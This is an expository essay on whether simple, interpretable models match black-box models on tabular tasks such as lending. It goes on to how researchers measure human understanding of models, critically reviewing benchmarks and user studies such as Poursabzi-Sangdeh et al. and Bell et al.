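Rudin thinks that many comparisons make simple models look worse than they are by using only linear ones. A linear model has to raise or lower risk by the same amount for every year of age, whereas the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model, or GAM, can follow that shape, because it gives each input its own curve:

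score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

To use a GAM by hand, the loan officer would read one value off each curve and add up the values. With ten curves she could do this in a minute or so, so the GAM is a simple model in the sense used here. A GAM with several hundred curves is not simple in this sense, although researchers usually class GAMs as interpretable whatever their size.

Separate curves cannot express every pattern. If missed payments mattered only for applicants with large debts, a model that added one curve for payments to another for debts would make wrong predictions for some applicants. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs perform worse when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

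Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on such data. The result refutes the view that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but a GAM may still be less accurate than a black box on some datasets.

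Older evidence suggests near-ties between simple and complex models more than exact ties. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

In a comparison on 90 data sets, the best complex model beat the best simple one on 68.89% of them, as measured by F1, which is explained below. The gap was small on most data sets and very large on a few. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes the same comparison but reports that a simple model could replace a complex one on almost 70% of the data sets without losing any accuracy. That widely publicised claim is defensible only if small losses don't count. Still, the simple models had at most seven rules, nodes or coefficients, so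 even near-ties are impressive.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, of 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. It included no black-box models, so it cannot show how often simple models match complex ones. It does show how much accuracy depends on the choice of simple model. For predicting a number, the Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of GAM, ranked first and linear models ranked near the bottom. For choosing between two classes, as in lending, the same GAM had a slight lead, one method did badly, and the rest were hard to tell apart.

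One of their results doesn't fit the noise argument well. In the tasks with numerical outcomes, noise seemed to lower the scores of nearly all methods about equally, though one might expect it to hurt the more flexible ones most. However, their measure of noise also picks up irregular patterns and sparse data, and all of their methods were fairly restricted.

### Foundation models for tables

Complex models for tables have improved since much of this work was done. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks that developers train in advance, mostly on artificial tables. The bank would give such a model its past loans and a new application, and the model would return a prediction without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that one such model outperforms carefully tuned tree-based models.

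Developers often test models for tabular data on the benchmark from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which contains 51 real-world tables chosen by hand from 1,053 candidates. It rates methods with Elo, the system used for chess players, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. In an October 2026 ranking in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), the foundation model TabFM led with 1,883 points, and the best linear entry had 1,033. With a gap of 850 points, the linear entry should win fewer than one in a hundred comparisons with TabFM.

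The ranking has several limits as evidence that simple models no longer match complex ones. Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a method that always wins by a tenth of a percentage point can have an enormous lead. The best linear entry also combines many linear models, so it is a poor example of a model that a person can work through by hand. And if Rudin is right about age, even a single linear model represents simple models poorly.

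In *TabTune* (2025), foundation models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, averaging about 85–88% against 83–86%. A simple model that only just matched the boosted trees would now be behind the foundation models by that amount.

The gap in rankings is also narrower on a harder benchmark, BeyondArena, which includes tests on later time periods and new groups of cases. On its 98 classification tables, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2026) lists a linear model at 949 points, the boosted-tree method CatBoost at 1,169 and the paper's own foundation model at 1,219. The 220-point gap implies that the linear model should beat CatBoost in about 22% of comparisons.

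These results weaken Rudin's statement that neural networks have made no progress on noisy problems. The noise argument concerns models that learn only from the data at hand, and training on other tables may reduce how much noise hurts a complex model's accuracy. But the rankings do not separate noisy tables from predictable ones, so they can't show whether complex models have become more accurate than simple ones in lending or recidivism. Researchers are also only beginning to understand the models that produce any gain. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) says very little is known about how these models work internally.

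### What counts as a tie, and as simple

These studies use different measures of performance, and two models can tie on one and not on another. Suppose that 200 of the bank's 1,000 borrowers defaulted, and that its two models made the following predictions:

| | Rule list | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults correctly predicted, of 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Repayers wrongly predicted to default, of 800 | 50 | 100 |
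| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

F1 is twice the number of correctly predicted defaults, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the total number of errors. Both models make 150 errors, but the forest finds more of the defaults, so its F1 is higher. A study that used F1, as Billa and colleagues did, would report that the forest was clearly better. A bank that cared more about not turning away good customers might prefer the rule list.

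For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena uses AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases by risk. Three rules can sort applicants into only three risk levels, and applicants at the same level are tied in the ranking. The forest can use hundreds of levels, so it may well have a higher AUC even if its accuracy is the same. The two models may therefore perform equally well for an analyst who needs yes-or-no decisions but not for one who needs to set interest rates.

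The two models could also tie by chance. If they disagree on 100 of the 1,000 loans, the gap between their accuracy scores has a standard error of about one percentage point. An exact tie is therefore compatible with a true difference of up to about two points in either direction, which is as large as some of the reported gains from foundation models.

Of these benchmarks, only *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* tests whether people understand the simple models, with a user study of five common algorithms on four data sets. Kruschel and colleagues examined the charts that their GAMs produce. INSEAD Knowledge relies on a psychological theory that people can take in about seven items. Billa and colleagues counted the non-zero coefficients in linear models and the nodes in trees, arguing that people's judgements of comprehensibility are subjective and almost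 impossible to standardise across types of model. They allowed trees of up to six levels, which can contain 63 tests. They also counted the nearest-neighbour method as interpretable, although it has no short rule to read and makes each prediction by searching past cases for similar ones.

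## How human understanding of a model is measured

Counting a model's coefficients is easier than testing people, which few researchers do. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Of those, 128 tested a method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

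The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers whose abstracts mentioned only a "user study". It looked for a word like "user" or "human" next to one like "test", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study". Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold correction would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which tested a method on users. Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Some papers only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, and 13 of the 128 did not report how many people took part.

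### Understanding as a set of abilities

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so they have to infer it from what people can do. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose six groups of abilities, which run roughly from the least to the most demanding. For the loan officer, they would be:

- **Recognising** what an output refers to, for instance that a number is a risk of default.
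- **Assessing** whether an output is unreasonable.
- **Predicting** what the model will output for an applicant.
- **Intervening**, which means changing an applicant's facts, or the model itself, to get a chosen result.
- **Explaining** what caused an output, or how the model's parts produce it.
- **Designing** a model by specifying its parts and how they work together. Training a neural network does not count, because the developer never specifies how it works.

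The order has exceptions. For example, an engineer might be able to explain how a model reached an output without knowing enough about lending to assess that output.

This account replaces one vague question about the forest with several that researchers can answer by experiment. But whether a person counts as understanding the forest depends on how many of the abilities they must have. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts the account and requires only one. By that standard, an officer who knows only that 0.794 is a risk score already understands the forest in some sense. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, makes a simpler distinction between knowing how to do or decide something and knowing that something is the case, and allows degrees of both.

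Philosophers have objected that a person can show an ability without understanding anything. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) applies this objection to simulation and cites the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing the language. An officer who traces an applicant through a decision tree may be in a similar position. Speith and colleagues answer that a lucky guess is not a prediction and that repeating someone else's words is not explaining. Researchers can detect both, for instance by asking people to rephrase an explanation or to make predictions for many altered cases. Tests may also miss understanding that a person cannot put into words. Speith and colleagues concede that, on a demanding view of understanding, tests of ability are only fallible evidence of it.

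### Seven measures

Researchers commonly use seven measures, and people can do well on each of them without the ability it is supposed to test.

| Measure | What the person does | Ability tested | How to do well without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output for a new case | Predicting | Guess the true answer, or the model's most common output |
| Counterfactual simulation | Sees a case and its output, then predicts the output for an altered version | Predicting, and part of intervening | Always answer "no change", if few changes matter |
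| Detecting mistakes | Departs from the model's output when it is wrong | Assessing | Distrust every output |
| Naming the decisive input | Says which fact mattered most | Part of explaining | Choose the fact that ought to matter, or read it off a chart |
| Stating the rule | Describes how the model decides | Explaining | Repeat the wording of an explanation |
| Time taken | Completes one of the tasks above | None by itself | Answer quickly and carelessly |
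| Self-reported understanding | Rates their own understanding | None | Feel confident |

For a model with a fixed set of outputs, forward simulation gives a simple score. If mᵢ is the model's output for case i, gᵢ is the person's guess of that output, and there are n cases, then:

simulation accuracy = (number of cases in which gᵢ = mᵢ) / n

The formula does not include the true answer, so if the forest wrongly predicts that a borrower will default, the officer still scores a point for predicting "default".

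When the output is a number, an exact match is too much to ask. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had people guess what price a model would predict for an apartment, and used the distance between the two:

simulation error = average of |mᵢ − gᵢ|

If the forest puts an applicant's risk at 30% and the officer guesses 20%, her error on that case is ten percentage points.

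The same researchers measured how well people detect a model's mistakes. Participants saw the model's price for an apartment, then estimated what the apartment had sold for. Some apartments had odd features, such as more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. A large gap between the model's price and a participant's estimate suggests that the participant noticed the problem, but it could also mean that the participant ignored the model throughout. The gap is therefore informative only when compared with the gap for ordinary apartments, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also recorded.

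Counterfactual simulation comes closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. Hase and Bansal (2020) believe their paper, *Evaluating Explainable AI*, was the first to measure it for machine-learning models. They showed participants an input, its true label and the model's output, and asked what the model would output for an altered version of the input. Half of the alterations left the output unchanged, so a participant who always answered "no change" would score 50%. But realistic alterations are hard to generate. One altered review praised a film as "vibrant with devoid events".

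Time alone is a poor measure of understanding. In an experiment described below, the time people spent on each of four kinds of explanation differed by about 13 seconds (2.94 to 3.16 minutes), but the share who correctly judged what the explanation said ranged from 50% to 85%.

### Why a high score can mean very little

Suppose a model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and is right about 85% of them. A reader who knows nothing about the model, but can always tell what a critic thought, predicts its outputs by giving the true answer every time. Her guess matches the model's output whenever the model is right, so her simulation accuracy is 85%.

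She does not have to be perfect. If a person is right on a share p of cases, the model is right on a share a, and their errors are independent, then with two possible outputs:

simulation accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

A loan officer who is right about 80% of borrowers would correctly predict the forest's output 71% of the time without thinking about the forest at all. She would do better if she and the forest tend to be wrong about the same borrowers.

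This matters especially when two models are equally accurate. A participant who ignores both models and guesses the true answer will get about the same score on the rule list as on the forest. A researcher might then conclude that people understand the two models equally well, even though the participants paid attention to neither.

Hase and Bansal removed this shortcut by choosing test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. A reader who always gives the true answer then scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. But people would never meet this mix of cases in practice, so their score does not measure how well they would predict the model in ordinary use.

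A lopsided model offers another shortcut. If the forest predicts repayment for 750 of 1,000 applicants, an officer who always says "repayment" scores 75%. A simple correction takes the observed score s and the score c that a person could get without knowing the model:

corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

An officer who scores 85% on the forest has a corrected score of (0.85 − 0.75) / 0.25, or 0.4. Her score is 40% of the way from uninformed guessing to perfect prediction. The correction has the same form as error consistency, which also removes the agreement expected by chance.

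Prior knowledge is harder to calculate, so researchers measure it. To find out how much an explanation helps, they compare it with a baseline:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

In Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. Before seeing any explanations, participants averaged about 70% on forward simulation and 63% on counterfactual simulation, so reporting only the final scores would have overstated how much the explanations helped.

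Hase and Bansal attribute any gain entirely to the explanations. But participants also had a second chance to study the examples, which might have helped by itself. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown whether it did.

A forward test must also use different cases for the explanations and the predictions, because some explanations reveal the model's output. LIME, a common feature-attribution method that fits a simple linear model around one case, shows the model's likely output along with the reasons for it. People tested on that same case could read the output from the explanation without understanding the model.

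### Predicting a model without being able to state its rule

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed a task in which prior knowledge could not help. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The researchers simulated the AI using a rule they had fixed in advance. Each curve contained one planted feature, a peak in class A or a valley in class B, that took up 30 of the curve's 200 points. The rest of the curve wandered at random and had accidental peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily pick out the planted one.

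A heatmap, made to look like a feature attribution, highlighted part of the curve. One group saw it aligned with the planted feature. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the feature. The heatmap did not show whether the feature was a peak or a valley, so participants had to work that out from the curve. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Both classes were equally common, so chance accuracy was .50.

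| Overlap with the planted feature | People | Mean simulation accuracy | Corrected for chance | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .38 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .25 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .09 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .05 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. Baer and colleagues also ran non-inferiority tests, which check whether any drop in accuracy between two groups is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, in this case .10, or two extra errors in 20 predictions. They could rule out a drop that large between 70% and 55%. Between 100% and 85%, the test was inconclusive because the observed drop was .066, but the data were compatible with anything from a drop of .148 to a gain of .017.

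Of the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, an accuracy of .8 or more, while many others stayed near chance. The averages hide this split. Someone tossing a coin would score that high about six times in a thousand, so luck cannot explain 23 such scores. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above .75. Less accurate explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the curves, while the rest were near chance anyway.

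Participants then described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine described something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. Of the 14 people who named this rule, 12 also predicted well, but at 85% overlap only 8 of the 17 who named it reached .8.

Perhaps the nine had learned to associate a shape under the heatmap with a label, without a correct idea of the rule. Or they may have known the rule but struggled to describe an abstract curve in a sentence or two. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and judging short answers is also uncertain, since the two coders at first disagreed on 27 of the 200. Still, a high simulation score is not enough to show that a person can explain a model. A loan officer might reliably predict the forest's refusals but give the refused applicants the wrong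 reasons.

We can learn more from this experiment about measurement than about complex models, because the rule was simple and the researchers did not train a model. Every group saw a heatmap, so we can't tell whether a badly placed one is just unhelpful or actually misleads people. The simulated AI never made a mistake, so participants who learned to classify the curves correctly had also learned to predict the AI. With a model that is right only 85% of the time, researchers could measure the two skills separately.

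### Feeling of understanding

Baer and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed. At 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, although people at both levels predicted the AI's decisions barely better than chance.

Ratings, including this one, of fully correct explanations correlated weakly to moderately with simulation accuracy (.28 to .43). With less correct explanations, most of the correlations were close to zero. Even in the fully correct group, the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among people who scored below .8. Self-reports were therefore least informative about the people who had failed to understand, although this comparison includes only 28 people.

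Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people could tell which explanations helped them. They asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well an explanation showed the reasons for a model's output. For film reviews, they estimated that raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in participants' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings may still have a small positive link to accuracy, but they aren't a reliable way to choose between explanations.

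People can also understand an explanation correctly and then read too much into it. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models, a linear model and a decision tree, predicted a person's risk of disease from measurements such as blood glucose. Both were simple, so the researchers could be sure that the explanations were accurate.

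Each participant saw four explanations: a chart of the most important inputs, a map of how the output varied with two inputs, a sentence describing a change that would have altered the output, and the model itself. For each explanation, they marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and the explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. The importance chart, for example, showed how much the model relied on each measurement but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk. The correct answer to a statement that higher insulin would raise the risk was therefore "cannot infer".

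When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% were right about the map, 68% about the chart, 53% about the sentence and 50% about the model itself. When it did not, the best result was 39%, for the sentence. People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the chart or the model were, on average, more confident than those who recognized that they could not draw one.

In Xuan and colleagues' study, people found the map and the chart easy and often over-read them, but they also over-read the model itself, which they found hard. Only the sentence about changes led to significantly less over-reading than the model. These data support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading.

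Participants may also have been reluctant to admit they could not tell. They chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight on average, although it was correct four times. A person who never chose it and guessed at random between "true" and "false" would be right on half of the other four statements, on average. The 50% score for the model itself may therefore reflect no understanding, even though participants could see all of it.

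### Predicting an AI and working with one

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) challenge forward simulation on different grounds. They call it a proxy task because researchers use it in place of the decisions people make with an AI's help. They ran two experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether a meal's fat content was above a given level. The AI supported its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

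In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They scored 64% whether the explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients, but most trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the second, people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them had both the AI's advice and its explanations. This time most trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredients. They rated their understanding of the AI about equally with both kinds of explanation.

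The prediction task had a flaw of the kind described above. Participants saw the true fat content of each meal, so anyone who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer would have scored about 75%. Participants averaged 64%. It is unclear what this score measured, and the lack of a difference between the explanations is weak evidence about which one people understood better.

The clearest reversal between the experiments was in trust and preference, which are not measures of understanding. The prediction scores missed a difference that appeared when people had to catch the AI's errors, but they did not favour the wrong explanation. Buçinca and colleagues therefore have a strong case against using prediction scores to forecast how well people will decide with an AI's help, but a weaker case against using them to measure understanding, because being able to predict a model's outputs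 is part of understanding it. Baer and colleagues regard helping people predict a model as a minimal requirement for an explanation, since one that cannot do so in a controlled task is unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because a prediction task forces people to study the explanations, which they can skip when making decisions. They found a hint of this in a third study, in which 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the AI that showed similar meals, as people had in the prediction experiment. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. If so, asking people to explain a model aloud may make them understand it better than they would in ordinary use.

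## Experiments that hold accuracy equal

When a simple model is less accurate than a complex one, it is hard to compare how well people understand them. For instance, people who just guess the true answer will seem to understand the more accurate model better. Two studies largely avoid this problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people models with matching predictions and varied how much of each model they could see. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared a random forest with two simpler models of similar accuracy.

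### Matching models of apartment prices

The first study consists of four experiments with 3,800 people in total, whom the researchers recruited online. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with a model to help them. The smaller model used two facts about an apartment:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

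The larger model kept these three numbers and added weights for six more facts, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Both models explain 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and picked ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were the same.

Some participants had the two-input model and others had the eight-input model. Within each group, about half could see the model's weights and the rest could see only its predictions. This 2 by 2 design separates the effect of a model's size from the effect of showing its weights. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment.

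In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. Those with a model saw its price, made their own estimate and then learned the true price. They went on to twelve new apartments, and for each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate. The averages for the ten ordinary apartments were:

| Group | Error in predicting the model | Own estimate's distance from the model's price | Own estimate's distance from the true price |
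|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-input model predicted its outputs much better than any other group did. Their error was 45% lower than that of people with the hidden eight-input model, even though the two models were equally accurate and gave the same outputs.

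Showing the weights helped only with the smaller model, where it cut the error by $74,000 with two inputs. With eight inputs, it raised the error by $22,000, an increase that was barely statistically significant. In analyses they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that people who saw all eight weights did worst on every measure in the table. They were the worst at predicting the model, followed it least, and made the least accurate estimates of the true price. The last two differences were small. Their price estimates were at most $16,000 worse than any other group's, or about 1% of the average price.

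Even the best group, who could see the smaller model's formula, missed its predictions by 11% of the average price. Calculating the exact prediction takes two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, so most of them presumably estimated instead. The model easily passes Lipton's test of simulatability, but people do not always work through a model when they can.

The researchers had also expected people to follow the small, visible model more closely. On these ten apartments the models were off by about $180,000 on average, so people would have done better to copy the model's price than to adjust it. But people's estimates differed from the model's predictions about as much with the visible two-input model as with the hidden eight-input model. The published statistics make a true gap of more than about $20,000 unlikely.

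A second experiment, with 750 new people, divided all the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. People's errors in predicting the model's output were $12,000, $26,000, $20,000 and $22,000, listed in the same order as in the table. People again followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one.

### Correcting a large mistake

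The last two of the twelve apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Because the models add $350,000 for every bathroom, they priced these apartments far too high. One, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000. The two-input model predicted $1.2 million and the eight-input model $1.1 million. The researchers invented the other, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models predicted $1.5 million for it.

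People who could see the model's weights were worse at spotting its mistake on the invented apartment, contrary to the researchers' intuition. Their estimates averaged $1.48 million with two inputs and $1.38 million with eight, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million when the weights were hidden. The second experiment produced the same pattern. On the real apartment, the groups strayed from the model's price by similar amounts, but people who saw the weights were further from the true price. People without a model did better on this apartment than people with one.

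The researchers suggest two causes. One is information overload, where a screen full of numbers draws attention away from the odd apartment. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen or given. People who could see the small model predicted its excessive price quite well, and that prediction was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. People who could not see the weights wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the extra bathrooms, so they started from a lower number.

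So people corrected the mistake better partly because they understood the model worse. A large correction helps someone buying an apartment, but as the researchers point out, it does not show that she knows why the model went wrong. If someone predicts the model's $1.5 million estimate and then accepts it, she understands the model's behaviour but has poor judgement about apartments.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, removed the step in which people predicted the model. Participants first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments without a model. They then saw the model and revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate a standard measure called weight of advice. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction, then:

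weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

A person who first estimates a price of $1 million, sees the model predict $1.4 million and revises the estimate to $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. Someone who adopts the model's price has a weight of 1.

On this measure too, people followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one. They also didn't follow the hidden model more closely when the researchers presented its predictions as a human expert's. But showing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting the large mistakes. Perhaps people had already noticed an apartment's strange layout while pricing it themselves.

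Showing people a model's weights had small effects on how closely they followed it, which do not show up in the comparison of just two groups. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of either model departed from its price by about $12,000 more than people who did not. In the third, the signs of the published test statistics imply that people who saw the weights stayed slightly closer to the model's price. Because the effect is small and changes direction, it gives little support to any general claim that showing a model's weights makes people rely on it more or less.

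The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation on 800 people. It used only the two-input model and again left out the prediction step, so people had no guess of their own to anchor on. Half of them saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which they should take into account. A second invented apartment was stranger still, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

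| Apartment, and the model's price | No message, weights shown | No message, weights hidden | Message, weights shown | Message, weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people again corrected the model less if they saw its weights, but the researchers found no significant difference with the message. The gap appeared without a model prediction to anchor on, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. The harm from showing the model also seems easy to prevent, at least when someone knows which cases are unusual.

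### The limits of a linear model

All of these models are linear. Even the larger one needs only eight multiplications and some addition, so it is a simple model in the sense used here. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues deliberately left out neural networks. If people had understood a network less well, the cause could have been the way it was presented, its fidelity or its huge number of inputs, and the researchers could not have told which.

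They argue that the hidden models can still represent complex ones, since participants had no reason to believe that a linear formula produced the predictions. That is reasonable for questions of trust, such as how closely people follow a model they cannot see. The argument is weaker for questions about how well people can predict a model's outputs. A linear formula adds the same amount for every bathroom, and people may learn that pattern from ten examples. A forest can treat a second bathroom differently in a small apartment and a large one, which would probably make its outputs harder to learn.

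Participants were never told that the two models were equally accurate. The researchers wonder whether people would have viewed the two-input model differently if they had known that six more inputs would not make it more accurate. Their experiments therefore show what people understand when accuracy is equal, but not whether knowing that it is equal helps them.

### A forest, a tree and a formula

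Bell and colleagues used a complex model in two surveys, one of 168 people who worked in primary or secondary education and one of 168 who worked in property. The education models used records of 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail the final year. The housing models used 21,613 sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

The researchers trained several kinds of model and used three of them in the surveys. They measured accuracy and "precision at 25%", which is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct among the cases it ranks in the top quarter. They included the second measure because they imagined a school that could tutor only a quarter of its students and a tax office that could inspect only a quarter of houses.

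| Model | In the surveys | Education: accuracy | Education: precision at 25% | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Yes | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Linear regression | Yes | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | Yes | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Extra trees (another kind of forest) | No | 85% | 65% | 89% | 77% |
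| Logistic regression | No | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Baseline that ignores the inputs | No | 77% | 20% | 75% | 20% |

The education forest and the linear model tie exactly on both measures. The other pairings are looser, and the education tree is five percentage points less accurate than the forest. (The education data also had a flaw. Two of the inputs, absences and failures, covered the year that the models were supposed to predict, which made the task easier for all of them.)

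Bell and colleagues emphasise that the best black box beat the best interpretable model by seven points on precision for housing. That black box was XGBoost, which nobody in the surveys saw. The forest shown to the property workers had the same precision as the tree, 78%. The seven-point gap therefore can't show that any one model was both more precise than the simple models and at least as well understood.

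Each participant worked with the forest and one interpretable model, either the tree or the linear model, in random order. Some saw the forest with attributions from SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's output among its inputs, and the rest saw it without them. Everyone received an overview of each model that included the overall importance of each input. People with the tree also saw its diagram, and people with the linear model saw its formula.

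For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house. They then looked at another case with its output and named the input that mattered most to the model overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

On the prediction task, the researchers found no significant difference between the forest and the interpretable models (p = 0.296 in both surveys). Education workers did best with the forest without attributions, though no presentation differed significantly from the tree. Property workers did best with the forest with attributions, and predicted both the linear model and the forest without attributions significantly less well than the tree. The overall comparison for property workers therefore averages a good and a bad result for the forest, and does the same for the interpretable models.

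On the importance task, the published counts of people's answers show how large the differences were:

| Presentation | Education: correct answers | Housing: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forest with attributions | 87 of 91 (96%) | 75 of 88 (85%) |
| Forest without attributions | 60 of 69 (87%) | 45 of 72 (63%) |
| Linear model | 72 of 77 (94%) | 71 of 84 (85%) |
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) | At most 30 of 76 (39%) |

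People struggled most with the tree. According to Bell and colleagues, they tended to choose the input in its first test or in a test at the bottom as the most important, even though the correct answer was in the overview. In the housing survey, 30 people chose the living area, 24 the area above ground and 20 the house's grade. A diagram that shows every step of a decision can evidently mislead people about which input matters most.

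In both surveys, people rated the interpretable models as significantly more confusing than the forest. Property workers also felt that they understood the interpretable models less well (p = 0.014). Education workers' ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly (p = 0.094). Bell and colleagues say that all four measures showed no difference between black-box and interpretable models, but the differences were significant in three of their four tests of self-reports.

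### How much weight the lack of a difference can bear

Bell and colleagues conclude that black-box models may be as explainable to users as interpretable ones. That cautious conclusion is fair, but the surveys are too coarse to show that the two are equally explainable. Each person made only one yes-or-no prediction per model, and a random guess would be right half the time. Each survey also used only four student or house profiles. If one of those four was an easy case for the forest, the result would change, and adding participants would not fix that.

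A non-significant result also does not rule out a real difference. The test on the prediction task compares each person's two answers, and its value implies that only about 33 of 160 people were right about one model and wrong about the other. They split 20 to 13, which is compatible with a true gap of about 11 percentage points. On the importance task in education, people were right about the forest 147 times out of 160 and about the interpretable models 137 times (p = 0.087), so the forest's true lead could be anywhere from zero to about 13 points. To show that people understood the forest about as well as the interpretable models, the researchers would have needed a non-inferiority test.

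Some of the published statistics are also puzzling. The result for the prediction task is identical in both surveys, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. For the importance task in housing, the reported p-value is 0.108. But people gave 120 correct answers out of 160 with the forest and at most 101 with the interpretable models, and no pairing of those answers gives a p-value above about 0.07. Based on the counts alone, people may well have done better with the forest on this task.

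That would still be weak evidence about whether they understood the model. The overview ranked the inputs by importance, so it showed the answer for every model, and people given SHAP attributions usually saw the answer a second time. The task partly measured whether people could read a chart and ignore a distracting diagram. The question also confused some people, who named the input that mattered most for the particular student or house they were shown instead of the one that mattered most overall. Bell and colleagues think the scores are therefore too low.

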